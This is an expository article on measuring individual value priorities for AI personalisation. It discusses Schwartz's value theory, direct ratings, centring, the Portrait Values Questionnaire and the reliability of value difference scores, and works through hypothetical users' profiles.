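# Measuring an Individual's Value Priorities for AI Personalisation: Direct Ratings and Psychometric Methods

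## What an AI system needs to know about a person's values

Measuring value priorities means finding out which broad goals, such as security, independence or care for others, matter most to a particular person. Systematic work goes back to 1973, when the psychologist Milton Rokeach described a method in which people rank a set of values by personal importance, as Jacoby (2011) recounts in *Measuring Value Choices*. Social scientists wanted the rankings to explain attitudes and behaviour, and developers of AI assistants can now use them for personalisation. Users can already describe what they want in settings pages and custom instructions, and they mostly do so in broad words like accurate, safe or concise, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) observe in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. Several research groups also propose to adapt language models to individual profiles.

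The difficulty starts when two things a person cares about conflict. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) imagine an assistant that answers a thesis supervisor's email while she is away. A student asks for an extension after a family emergency. The supervisor values consistency and has refused extensions before, so the assistant sends a polite refusal in her name. But she would have said yes, because in a case this severe her care for the student outweighs consistency.

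Such conflicts are fairly common when people ask for advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used a language model to classify 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. It identified 92 requests for personal advice and found a tension between values in 23 of them (25%). With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 35%, and the count leaves out conflicts that surface later in a conversation.

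To avoid the refusal, the assistant needed to know more than that the supervisor values both consistency and care. It also needed to know which of the two she puts first, how large a benefit to a student would make her bend a rule, and whether a family emergency changes the answer.

### Values, preferences and attitudes

A value is a broad goal or standard that a person uses to judge options across many situations. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a single action, object or situation. Most of the recent AI work uses the theory of values developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* illustrates the difference with the European Social Survey of 2002–3, in which more than 35,000 respondents completed a values scale and said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement with that statement is an attitude.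 People who gave a high priority to conformity and tradition tended to agree less, and people who gave a high priority to hedonism (pleasure) or universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) tended to agree more. This one attitude was linked to at least four values, so a person's answer alone could not show how highly they ranked any of them.

A preference ranks one option above another, such as one job over another or a short reply over a long one. Hegemann and colleagues place goals, which are what someone is trying to achieve in a given task, between values and preferences. Two people can share a preference but hold different values behind it. For example, a woman stays in a permanent job because she dislikes risk, while her colleague stays because his salary pays for his father's care. If both are offered a better-paid temporary contract, he may accept and she may decline. An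 assistant that has stored only "prefers permanent jobs" cannot predict this difference. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use the same point to argue for value profiles, which list a person's scores on all the values measured. They argue that past choices show how a user behaves in particular interactions, whereas a profile can carry over to new situations.

AI researchers often don't distinguish values from preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and concluded that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. These percentages are rough, because the annotators agreed on about 75% of their judgments about definitions and 86% of those about preferences.

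### Four things that "importance" can mean

The word "important" is ambiguous when applied to values. It can refer to four quantities, and an assistant can use each one differently.

Absolute importance is how much a value matters to a person when she considers it alone. An assistant could set a threshold, such as 0.8, and ask the user before sending any message that would damage a value she rates above it. But a value can matter a good deal in absolute terms and still come low among a person's concerns. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 121 people rated how similar they were to people described as holding various values, on a scale from 1 to 6. Hedonism averaged 4.31, which is on the "like me" side of the scale but 0.12 points below the participants' own averages across all the items. A threshold at 4 would protect pleasure for the average participant, while a system that kept only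 differences from each person's average would list it among the lesser concerns. Subtracting that average, which researchers call centring, removes the absolute level, which cannot be recovered from the centred scores. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of how conversations with language models shift people's priorities, warns that centred profiles cannot establish a decline in absolute endorsement.

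A rank order lists a person's values from most to least important. An AI assistant can use it to break a tie. If two draft replies are otherwise equally good, the assistant sends the one that serves the higher-ranked value. But some people's ratings give no order. In the data that Chen and colleagues analysed, 33 of 1,396 participants rated all seven qualities of AI responses as equally important. A rank order also doesn't show how much more important one value is than another. Poole and Jahanbakhsh therefore judge AI responses by two measures. The first, a rank correlation, checks whether the values in a response come in the user's order, but it is the same whether her top value leads by a little or a lot. The second, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the proportions differ and is zero when the two distributions are identical.

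The third quantity is the trade-off weight: how much a stated gain on one value counts against a stated loss on another in a given choice. With trade-off weights an assistant can score options. For the supervisor's inbox the score for granting an extension might be

score = (weight of care × gain to the student) − (weight of consistency × damage to the rule).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that consistency has a weight of 1.5 and care a weight of 1, and that any exception does 0.3 units of damage to the rule. A student who would otherwise lose a year gains 0.8 units from an extension, so the score is 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35 and the assistant grants it. A student who wants a free weekend gains 0.2, so the score is −0.25 and the assistant refuses. Consistency has the larger weight in both cases, but the assistant favours care in the first because more is at stake for the student. Ratings and ranks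 don't contain the amounts this calculation needs, so researchers have to measure trade-off weights separately. Smart and colleagues include a related economic idea among the meanings of "value" in the social sciences, namely how much people are willing to give up to get something.

In that example the stakes changed but the weights did not. Weights can change too, and so can the set of values that are relevant to a choice. This is importance in a particular situation, and an assistant can use it to adapt to the request, for example by considering tradition in a question about a wedding but not in one about tax software. Schwartz (2022) argues that a value must be both important to the person and relevant in the context to influence action. Evidence for the second condition comes from priming experiments, in which researchers bring an idea to mind and then look for its effects. *Values psychological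 perspectives* (2015) gives an example in which valuing loyalty and valuing acceptance of authority are each associated with greater trust in government, but only when the context brings to mind functions of government related to those values. Relationships may matter in the same way. The supervisor may well be strict with her students but lenient with her children. *Value Faces* (2026) contrasts the single ranking that a standard questionnaire produces with the values that a particular relationship brings out.

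### Schwartz's circle of values

Building a profile requires choosing which values to include. Most of the AI studies above take their list from Schwartz, who derived ten basic values from three requirements of human life: the needs of individuals as organisms, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. To test whether he had missed any, local researchers in 18 countries added survey items for values they thought were missing. Schwartz reports that the new items correlated as expected with the existing ten values and revealed no additional value.

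The theory also describes how acting on one value affects others. Achievement conflicts with benevolence, because seeking success for oneself tends to get in the way of helping people who need one's help. Achievement is compatible with power, because seeking success fits well with seeking authority over others. Schwartz therefore arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motivation, and the further apart two values lie, the more their motivations conflict. Two contrasts summarise the circle: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence.

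Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, cut the same circle into 19 narrower values.

| Part of the circle | Earlier version (10 values) | Refined version (19 values) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism (shared with self-enhancement) | Self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, stimulation, hedonism |
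| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Achievement, power over people, power over resources, face (borders on conservation) |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Personal security, societal security, tradition, conformity to rules, interpersonal conformity, humility (borders on self-transcendence) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Caring, dependability, concern for all people, protection of nature, tolerance |

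Splitting a broad value into narrower ones can matter a great deal. In an earlier study from Italy, Spain and Germany that Schwartz and colleagues cite, people who valued societal security highly were much more likely to think that immigration has bad consequences, but personal security did not predict that view at all. A single score for "security" would have hidden this difference.

Schwartz reports support for the original circle in samples from 67 nations. To test the refined version, the team surveyed 6,059 people in ten countries, nearly two thirds of them students, and could statistically distinguish the 19 values. The order around the circle was largely as predicted, though earlier data had already left the position of protecting nature uncertain. The team notes in a footnote that the distances between values may be unequal, so values on opposite sides of the circle are likely to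 conflict but are not necessarily the ones that conflict most. An assistant can therefore use the circle to guess where a user will feel torn, but not how strongly.

Schwartz writes that people do pursue competing values, but through different acts, at different times and in different settings. Almost any single action serves some values at the expense of others, so it is guided by how important the values it serves are to the person compared with the values it harms. This is why he treats priorities as relative. To predict whether a man who values security will quit his job to start a business, for example, one must also know how much he values independence. A value priority, in this sense, is the importance of a value to a person relative to that person's other values.

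Smart and colleagues object that Schwartz's theory settles every conflict between values by a single hierarchy of importance, whereas ethnographers and some psychologists find that values change more and depend more on circumstances. The theory's condition of relevance partly answers this objection, since it allows different values to matter on different occasions. The objection is stronger against a system that stores one ranking and applies it to every request.

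### Reliability and validity

Any measurement can go wrong in two ways, one of which is random error. Jacoby writes a person's answer about a value as *I* + *e*, where *I* is how important the value really is to her and *e* is random error, which varies from one occasion to the next and averages out to zero. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. It is close to 1 when people's true levels differ widely and the errors are small. If someone gives noticeably different answers on Monday and Thursday, with nothing having happened in between, reliability is poor. Averaging several answers from the same person improves it, because the errors tend to cancel out.

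Validity is whether a score reflects what it is supposed to reflect. Averaging repeated ratings does not improve validity, because a person who marks everything high out of habit will do so each time, and her scores will be consistent but misleading. Validity also depends on how the score is used. The same rating may be a decent measure of absolute importance but a bad measure of a trade-off weight. Jacoby raises this kind of concern about ratings, arguing that feelings about values are comparative and that rating one value at a time does not capture the comparison.

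### Ana's five ratings

Suppose a user, Ana, has rated five values from 0 (unimportant) to 1 (extremely important), giving caring 0.95, self-direction 0.90, security 0.85, achievement 0.80 and tradition 0.50. These are direct ratings, meaning that she scored each value without comparing it with the others. She now asks her assistant whether she should leave a permanent job to work freelance.

Ana's two most relevant values, self-direction and security, are in opposed parts of Schwartz's circle, and her ratings of them differ by 0.05. If that is also the true gap, and each rating has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, she would put the two values in the opposite order about one time in four. The size of the error is an assumption, because she has rated her values only once. "Security" might also mean either her own safety or that of society. Her 0.80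 for achievement is high on the scale but exactly equal to her average rating.

An assistant might also have guessed much of Ana's order without asking her. Macmillan's *Ten Cross-cultural Values, Ranked by Importance*, a textbook table, puts benevolence first, self-direction second, universalism third and security fourth. Ana did not rate universalism, but if it is left out and caring is counted as benevolence, her top three values are in the same order. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 107 of the 121 participants put self-transcendence above self-enhancement, as Ana does when she rates caring above achievement.

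Going freelance would give her more freedom and a less certain income. What may the assistant conclude from 0.90 and 0.85?

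## Asking people to rate each value from 0 to 1

Ana can rate her values directly on one screen in a few minutes. But her ratings depend partly on the wording of the question, the labels on the scale and what she did just before, any of which could easily shift a rating by 0.05.

### Setting up the question

Ana needs to know what she is rating and by what standard. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 57 abstract terms as guiding principles in their lives, and a few words in brackets explain each term. *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) gives the example of pleasure, which is explained as "gratification of desires". An assistant could ask "How important is each of these as a guiding principle in your life?" and list "Security (safety and stability for yourself and the people close to you)" among the items. With that explanation,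 the assistant would know whether Ana's 0.85 refers to her own safety or to society's.

The end labels should describe importance, here "unimportant" at 0 and "extremely important" at 1. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) instead asked 1,500 people how far they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses", on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Someone who is certain that accuracy is moderately important has no obvious place to put the slider on that scale. Agreement scales are also more likely to produce inflated ratings from people who tend to agree with whatever they read.

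The PRISM slider recorded a number from 0 to 100 but did not show it, to keep one score from influencing the next. Hiding the number is a drawback for an individual profile. On a slider ten centimetres long, the gap between Ana's scores for self-direction and security is five millimetres, which she could easily produce by accident. If she sees the numbers, she can set two values equal when she means to, though she will probably round to 0.8 or 0.9. For a profile that has to separate one person's values, showing the numbers is probably worth the risk of one score influencing another.

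The order of the items can also affect ratings. The PRISM survey randomised the order for each participant, so each attribute appeared about equally often in every position, as Chen and colleagues explain. This balances order effects across a sample, but Ana sees only one order. It would help her more to read the whole list before rating anything. Schwartz's survey requires this, and in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021) he considers the requirement a problem for online use because the lists are long. The problem should be smaller with five or ten values, which fit on one screen.

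Schwartz reports that 90% of people need 10 to 20 minutes for the 57 items, or roughly 10 to 21 seconds each. At that pace, rating ten values would take about two to three and a half minutes.

People also seem to like being asked about their preferences. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants two years later. They were more favourable towards personalisation based on their own judgments and stated preferences than towards methods that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. This finding is about attitudes and doesn't show whether stated ratings predict what people choose.

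### What a rating can express

A strict ranking forces Ana to put either caring or self-direction first, but with ratings she can give both 0.90. In PRISM, 33 participants, about 2% of those analysed, gave all seven attributes the same rating. Some of them may have wanted to finish quickly. Others may have meant it, and *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) calls this "valid straightlining" when the things being rated are all popular. The ratings look the same in both cases, so an assistant that receives five identical numbers could ask the user whether she meant them.

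Ratings also show how much a person cares about the listed values overall. Someone who gives every value 0.1 is saying that nothing on the list matters much to her, so the assistant should ask what does. If she ranked the same values instead, one would still come first, and the assistant would prioritise it even though she hardly cares about it. Kirk and colleagues chose ratings for the AI responses in PRISM partly because researchers can turn ratings into a ranking but can't recover the ratings from a ranking.

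A scale from 0 to 1 doesn't let people show that they oppose a value. A man who is indifferent to tradition and a man who rejects it would both answer 0, although they would want different advice about a family wedding. Schwartz's survey includes a rating of −1 for this, labelled "opposed to my values". It may rarely be needed. In one of the samples that Borg and Bardi analysed, 327 British psychology students rated all 57 items and none chose −1. But students in one country are a narrow group, and a separate "I am against this" box would take little effort to add.

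Direct ratings depend on people being able to report their values. Schwartz points out that abstract items assume respondents have already put their values into words and can consult them directly. Ana, for example, may never have considered how much security matters to her before being asked to rate it.

### Ratings pile up at the top

Values are mostly things people approve of, so few people mark them low. Survey researchers call the result end-piling: ratings bunch at the upper end of the scale and differ little from each other. The PRISM survey shows how this looks on a scale of 0 to 100, which is the 0-to-1 scale with the decimal point moved. The items are attributes of AI responses, not general life values, so the numbers illustrate how people use such a scale and nothing about how they would rate security or tradition. These are the ratings of the 1,396 people whom Chen and colleagues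 analysed:

| Attribute of AI responses | Mean importance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | 14.3 |
| Factuality | 88.7 | 16.2 |
| Fluency | 86.8 | 16.2 |
| Safety | 80.5 | 25.1 |
| Diversity of viewpoints | 76.0 | 19.8 |
| Creativity | 69.8 | 22.2 |
| Reflecting the user's values | 54.2 | 26.3 |

The top three means lie within 3 points of each other. The mean for helpfulness is only 10.4 points below the top of the scale, which is less than one standard deviation, so many people must have rated it at or near the maximum. In contrast, Kirk and colleagues describe the ratings in the bottom row as almost normally distributed around the middle of the scale. The same people used the same slider for both items, so how much the ratings cluster near the maximum depends heavily on the item. The clustering is worst for qualities that hardly anyone would call unimportant, and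 these probably include several of Schwartz's values, such as caring for one's family and friends.

When someone rates most values near the top of the scale, small errors can change the order of those values, making it hard for an assistant to tell which matter more to that person. One remedy is to give people more room at the top. Schwartz's scale runs from −1 through 0 ("not at all important") to 7 ("of supreme importance"), so seven of its nine points express some degree of importance. He made the scale uneven because people in his pretests used the positive side more often. A slider could do the same by placing the label "important" at about 0.4, leaving more than half of the scale for stronger answers.

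Another remedy is to have people compare the values before they rate them. Beatty, Martin and colleagues, in *Improving Value Ratings*, tested this with 788 students and 421 of their parents in four countries. One group ranked nine values, did an unrelated task and then rated the same values on a nine-point scale. The other group only rated them. The researchers counted everyone who gave the same score to more than half of the values, with these results:

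| Country | Students, rating only | Students, ranking first | Parents, rating only | Parents, ranking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 49.8% | 18.2% | 29.5% | 22.3% |
| France | 17.9% | 4.4% | 23.3% | 19.2% |
| Denmark | 30.4% | 12.0% | 21.6% | 18.4% |
| Germany | 45.8% | 14.1% | 15.2% | 14.5% |

Ranking the values before rating them cut the share of such students by more than half in every country, although the French sample of 84 students was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Among the parents, ranking first made little difference. Beatty and colleagues suggest that ranking helps students more because they have had fewer occasions to think about their values. They also suggest that the parents, who filled in the questionnaire at home, had time to read all of it before rating anything. If so, showing Ana the whole list first may have much of the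 same effect as asking her to rank it.

Ranking a long list is tiring, and the marketing researchers McCarty and Shrum tested a shortcut in which people pick only their most and least important values before rating the whole list. In two experiments, they compared this shortcut with ranking every value before rating and with rating alone. They varied the list (the Rokeach Value Survey or the List of Values), the number of values (9 or 18) and the scale (1 to 10 or 0 to 100). Across all these variations, both preliminary tasks produced more differentiated ratings than rating alone, with fewer ratings piled up at the end of the scale. Moving from a ten-point scale to a hundred-point scale or a 0-to-1 slider is therefore unlikely to solve the problem of undifferentiated ratings without a preliminary task.

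Ratings can become more spread out without becoming more accurate. A person who has just named a favourite value may exaggerate its lead to stay consistent, so Beatty and colleagues put an unrelated task between ranking and rating to reduce this effect. McCarty and Shrum ran their next two experiments by mail with samples of the general population. People who first picked their most and least important values again gave more differentiated ratings, and these ratings had more robust relations with other variables than ratings from the plain procedure. This offers some reassurance, because random exaggeration would have weakened those relations. The results also make it less likely that preliminary tasks work only for students.

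Suppose Ana picks caring as her most important value and tradition as her least important, and rates them 1.00 and 0.30. She then rates the other values against these two, giving self-direction 0.80 and security 0.65. The gap between self-direction and security has grown from 0.05 to 0.15, so the assistant has somewhat better reason to treat self-direction as more important to her. If she instead rates both at 0.80, they are more likely to be equally important to her, because she rated them after looking at the whole list.

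### Habits of answering and the wish to look good

Two people with the same values can still use a scale differently, with one marking nearly everything high and the other giving high marks only to one or two favourites. The scoring instructions in *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* describe both types, as well as people in the middle, and call it critical to control for the difference when comparing individuals or groups. These habits are known as response styles, which include acquiescence (agreeing with an item whatever its content) and preferences for the midpoint or the extremes.

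Much of the difference between people's value ratings comes from how high each person rates values in general. In five samples from Britain, the United States and Iran, Borg and Bardi found that a single dimension accounted for between 27% and 46% of the variation in ratings of the ten basic values. People's positions on that dimension correlated almost perfectly with their average ratings (0.978 to 0.995). The main dispute over centring is whether this general level reflects a rating habit or the person's values.

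The wish to look good causes a different kind of error, because it raises the ratings of some values more than others. Most people would rather seem caring than power-hungry, even to software. Suppose Ana's honest rating of caring is 0.85, but she enters 0.95 because she would like to be a kinder person than she is. Someone who really is that kind would enter the same number. Subtracting Ana's average rating doesn't correct the error, because the extra 0.10 raises that average only from 0.78 to 0.80. Her centred score for caring is then +0.15 instead of +0.07, and her centred scores for the other four values are each 0.02 too low.

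An assistant can reduce the temptation by telling Ana what the ratings are for. If she knows that a high rating for caring will make the assistant suggest giving up weekends to help her relatives, she has a reason to be frank. But the same information could lead her to rate what she wants the assistant to do, which isn't quite the same as what matters to her.

### Numbers without a unit

Ana's 0.90 isn't based on a shared standard, as a weight in kilograms is, because "extremely important" means whatever she imagines as the extreme. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings of AI responses are less comparable between people than rankings would be, and that rating is more demanding and adds some noise.

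The size of a unit may vary even within one person's ratings. Ana's step from 0.50 to 0.55 could stand for a smaller difference in importance than her step from 0.90 to 0.95, where she has little room left on the scale. The ratio of her two ratings, about 1.06, is also not a trade-off weight, because nobody has told her how much security or freedom a unit represents.

Attaching consequences to the numbers is one way to give them a meaning. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, gave people controls for 19 of Schwartz's values and reordered posts according to the settings. Users saw the effect in real time and could turn down a setting that changed too much. In blind comparisons, participants could tell a feed ranked by their chosen values from the platform's usual feed, although this became harder when they combined several values.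 The settings have a definite meaning only for that feed, since someone who values achievement highly in their own life may not want to read about other people's promotions.

### Subtracting the person's average

The standard correction for differences in overall level is centring. Take a second user, Ben, who gives lower ratings than Ana throughout:

| Value | Ana's rating | Ben's rating | Centred score, both |
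|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.90 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Security | 0.85 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| Caring | 0.95 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Achievement | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Tradition | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

If Ben rarely gives high marks to anything, the correction is right. It gives him and Ana the same priorities, so an assistant looking for users similar to Ana would find him. Without it, he would appear to value security less than Ana values achievement. GESIS, a German social-science institute, recommends centred scores for comparing people and for relating values to other variables, for the same reason Schwartz treats priorities as relative. *Deflecting the Value Compass* applies the same logic to its questionnaire, where rating every item 5 expresses the same priorities as rating every item 3.

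But Ben may really care less about all five values, in which case centring would erase a true difference. If the assistant keeps its threshold of 0.8 for asking first, it will ask Ana about caring, self-direction and security but never ask Ben about any value. That would be unfair to Ben if his 0.75 reflects as much care as a higher rating from Ana.

Borg and Bardi argue that a person who rates all values low may not care much about such values as guiding principles, while a person with a high average may be more "value-guided". To test this, they used survey answers from 54,673 adults in 29 European countries and related average value ratings to measures of well-being, such as having a sense of direction in life. They conclude that averages can carry real information. The test is imperfect because some of the well-being items were positive statements like "I am always optimistic about my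 future", so someone who tends to agree with everything would score high on both values and well-being.

Other evidence on whether to correct for response styles is mixed. Borg and Bardi cite a study of personality questionnaires in which the answers of people with little formal education showed the expected five traits only after the researchers subtracted each person's average. They also cite a study that followed response styles over time and advised against correcting for them, because the styles overlap with personality and values.

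Using centred instead of raw ratings can change results considerably. In a meta-analysis that Borg and Bardi discuss, the correlation between valuing power and being agreeable was −0.25 with raw ratings and −0.57 with centred ones. The raw correlation reflects the ratings that agreeable people give power, and the centred one reflects how they rate power relative to everything else on the list.

Centring also does not remove differences in spread. Suppose a third user, Mara, gives caring 0.95, self-direction 0.85, security 0.75, achievement 0.65 and tradition 0.05. Her average is 0.65, and each of her centred scores is exactly twice Ana's. She may have stronger priorities than Ana, or she may just like to use the whole scale. Chen and colleagues divide each person's centred ratings by that person's standard deviation, which would give Mara and Ana identical scores. This removes the effect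 of a preference for extreme ratings, but it also removes any real difference in how strongly people prioritise. The division is impossible for people who rate every value the same, because their standard deviation is zero, so the analyses of relative priorities excluded the 33 participants who did this.

A centred score also depends on which values are on the list. If the assistant had never asked Ana about tradition, her average would be 0.875 and her score for security would fall from +0.05 to −0.025, although she had not changed her mind. An assistant should therefore compare centred scores only between people who rated the same values, and keep the raw ratings alongside them.

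Centring doesn't affect the decision about freelancing. It subtracts the same number from Ana's ratings for self-direction and security, so self-direction stays 0.05 higher. That gap may be an accident of where she let go of the slider, and the assistant can find out only by asking her about each value more than once.

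## Questionnaires that use several items for each value

An assistant can ask Ana about each value several times by giving her the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Its current version has 57 portraits, three for each of the 19 values in Schwartz's refined theory. Each portrait describes in one sentence what someone considers important in life. Ana rates how similar this person is to her on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".

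*An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* gives an example portrait for the protection of nature, describing a person who finds it important to look after the natural world. The portraits relevant to the decision about freelancing would resemble two from a shorter version of the questionnaire, which Borg, Hermann and colleagues (2019) reprint in *Do the PVQ and the IRVS scales for personal values support Schwartz’s value circle …?* One describes someone who wants to make her own decisions and plan her own activities. The other describes someone who wants to live in safe surroundings and avoids anything that might endanger her.

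### From 57 answers to a profile

To score the questionnaire, the assistant turns each answer into a number from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me) and averages the three numbers for each value. It then centres the results by subtracting Ana's average across all 57 answers. Suppose that average is 4.40 and that she gave these answers:

| Value | Ana's three answers | Average | Centred score |
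|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 6, 5, 6 | 5.67 | +1.27 |
| Self-direction in action | 5, 6, 5 | 5.33 | +0.93 |
| Personal security | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 | +0.27 |
| Achievement | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 | −0.07 |
| Tradition | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 | −1.73 |

Poole and Jahanbakhsh scored the answers of 959 Americans in this way to obtain the value profiles for their experiments.

Self-direction now leads security by 0.67 points. The lead is still fragile, because changing one answer by one step moves that value's average by a third of a point. If Ana had marked one self-direction portrait a step lower and one security portrait a step higher, the two values would have tied.

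Ana's order is also very common. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, analysed the answers of 53,472 people and listed the median of the groups' centred averages for each value. The medians were +0.79 for caring, +0.60 for self-direction in action, +0.28 for personal security, +0.08 for achievement and −0.72 for tradition, which is the same order as Ana's. Most of the groups were convenience samples and their averages may not be comparable, so these figures are not norms. They do suggest that the assistant would learn more from the size of the gaps between Ana's scores than from her ranking. Her score for self-direction is 0.67 above her score for personal security, about twice the 0.32 between the two medians.

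### Judging a person instead of rating a word

Schwartz developed the portraits partly because his earlier questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, worked less well with adolescents and people with less education. In that survey, Ana would rate terms such as "authority", which the German version quoted in *Wisdom and value orientations* explains as the right to lead and make decisions. She would need some idea of how far authority guides her life. With a portrait, she only has to decide whether a woman who likes telling others what to do is like her. Schwartz and Cieciuch consider this easy because people compare themselves with others all the time. Ana also doesn't need to have put her values into words beforehand.

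The direction of the comparison matters too. Ana judges how much the woman in the portrait is like her, not how much she is like the woman. Schwartz and Cieciuch reason that this keeps Ana's attention on what the woman wants, which is all Ana knows about her. If Ana started from herself, she might think of her own age or shyness, which are unrelated to the value.

Most of the faults of ratings remain. Ana can still say that every admirable person is like her, and she may overstate her resemblance to the caring woman because she wants to be like her. The scale has four options for similarity and only two for dissimilarity, to help separate answers that cluster at the similar end, but it doesn't make her choose between self-direction and security. Portraits also add an ambiguity, because someone who longs for adventure but leads a quiet life could answer according to what she wishes for or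 how she lives.

Borg and colleagues report that the Schwartz Value Survey and the PVQ produce very similar results, with the same ten values in the same order around the circle. This agreement is about how values relate to each other across many people, so one person could still get noticeably different scores on the two questionnaires.

### What extra items add

Suppose that a single item has a reliability of 0.50, so that half the variation in answers reflects real differences between people and half is random error. If Ana answers three such items and the assistant adds them up, the real part is the same each time. It triples, and its variance becomes nine times as large. The errors are independent and partly cancel, so their variance only triples. The reliability of the total is therefore 9 / (9 + 3) = 0.75. For any number of items, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the same result:

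reliability of *k* items = (*k* × *r*) / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of one item. With *k* = 3 and *r* = 0.50, the formula gives 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Dividing the total by three, as in PVQ scoring, would not change the reliability.

### Why priorities are harder to measure than levels

The decision about freelancing depends on the difference between two scores, which is less reliable than either score. The difference contains the errors of both, while whatever the two scores have in common cancels out. Take two scores that each have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.75, and that correlate 0.50 with each other. The variance of their difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.50 = 1. Each score contributes an error variance of 0.25, which makes 0.50 in total, so half of the variation in the difference is error. For two scores with equal spread, the general formula is:

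reliability of the difference = (average reliability of the two scores − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation)

In the example, this is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50. So with three items for each value, the difference between two values' scores is only as reliable as a single answer about one value.

More items help here as well, but the questionnaire soon becomes very long. This table extends the example to other lengths, keeping the underlying relationship between the two values the same:

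| Items per value | Reliability of one score | Reliability of a difference | Questions for 19 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 19 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 38 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 57 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 95 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 171 |

Few users would answer 171 items. But if the assistant needs to measure only self-direction and security, it could add six items for each, or 12 in total instead of 114. Someone would have to write and test these new items first, because the PVQ has only three per value.

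If each score has a standard deviation of one point, the random error in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.71, slightly more than Ana's lead of 0.67. For a person whose true gap was 0.67, the questionnaire would put the two values in the wrong order about one time in six. Ana's observed gap is also probably further from the average than her true gap, and the assistant should adjust for this. With a reliability of 0.50, the best estimate lies halfway between her observed gap and the average gap among comparable people. If that average is 0.3, the estimate for Ana is about 0.5.

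Some pairs of values are easier to rank than others. If two scores are uncorrelated, their difference is as reliable as the scores themselves, but it becomes less reliable as their correlation rises. Caring and dependability, which are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, will therefore usually be harder to rank than self-direction and security.

The habit of marking everything high makes raw scores look more reliable as measures of priorities than they are. It raises all of a person's answers consistently, so it counts as real variation in a raw score, but it cancels when the assistant subtracts one score from another or centres the scores. If all the values in the example correlated 0.50 with one another, centring would reduce the reliability of every score from 0.75 to 0.50.

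### Published reliabilities

Most studies of the PVQ report Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how closely people's answers to the items for one value agree. Across the 49 groups, Schwartz and Cieciuch found an average alpha of 0.70 for the 19 values. For 15 of the values, alpha exceeded 0.60 in at least 41 groups. The lowest average alphas were for self-direction in thought (0.65), achievement (0.60), personal security (0.58) and humility (0.47). These figures come from raw scores, so the reliability of priorities is probably lower.

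An alpha of 0.70 for three items corresponds to a reliability of about 0.44 for one item, a little below the 0.50 in the example above. The formula overestimates reliability when the added items differ in content. The four broad parts of the circle average about 14 items each, for which the formula gives an alpha of 0.92, but Schwartz and Cieciuch found 0.84.

They also compared the reliability of four questionnaires for the ten values of the earlier theory:

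| Questionnaire | Items | Average alpha | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current PVQ | 57 | 0.76 | 49 cultural groups |
| Earlier PVQ | 40 | 0.64 | 57 samples |
| Schwartz Value Survey | 57 | 0.61 | 94 samples |
| PVQ in the European Social Survey | 21 | 0.57 | 34 countries |

Length alone doesn't explain the ranking, since the Schwartz Value Survey is as long as the current PVQ but less reliable than the 40-item version. The portraits may not fully explain it either, because the samples differ. A review of personality measures, *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, also concluded that the PVQ versions have the best internal consistency among the questionnaires for Schwartz's values.

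Reliability also depends on who answers. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the 57 portraits to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60. The average alpha was 0.69, close to the international figure, but alpha for personal security was 0.57 among people aged 18 to 20 and 0.81 among those aged 41 to 50. An assistant may therefore need more items to measure how much a student values her own safety than to measure how much her parents value theirs.

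Alpha can be low because the items cover a broad value. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* reports alphas from 0.60 to 0.74 for the 21-item version and explains that high figures were not expected from two or three items about broadly defined values. Researchers could raise alpha by asking nearly the same question three times, but they would then measure less of the value. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest accepting the low reliability of the humility scores, because they can still predict attitudes and behaviour. This is reasonable in a study of thousands of people, where errors average out, but much less so for a single user, when the assistant has only that person's three answers.

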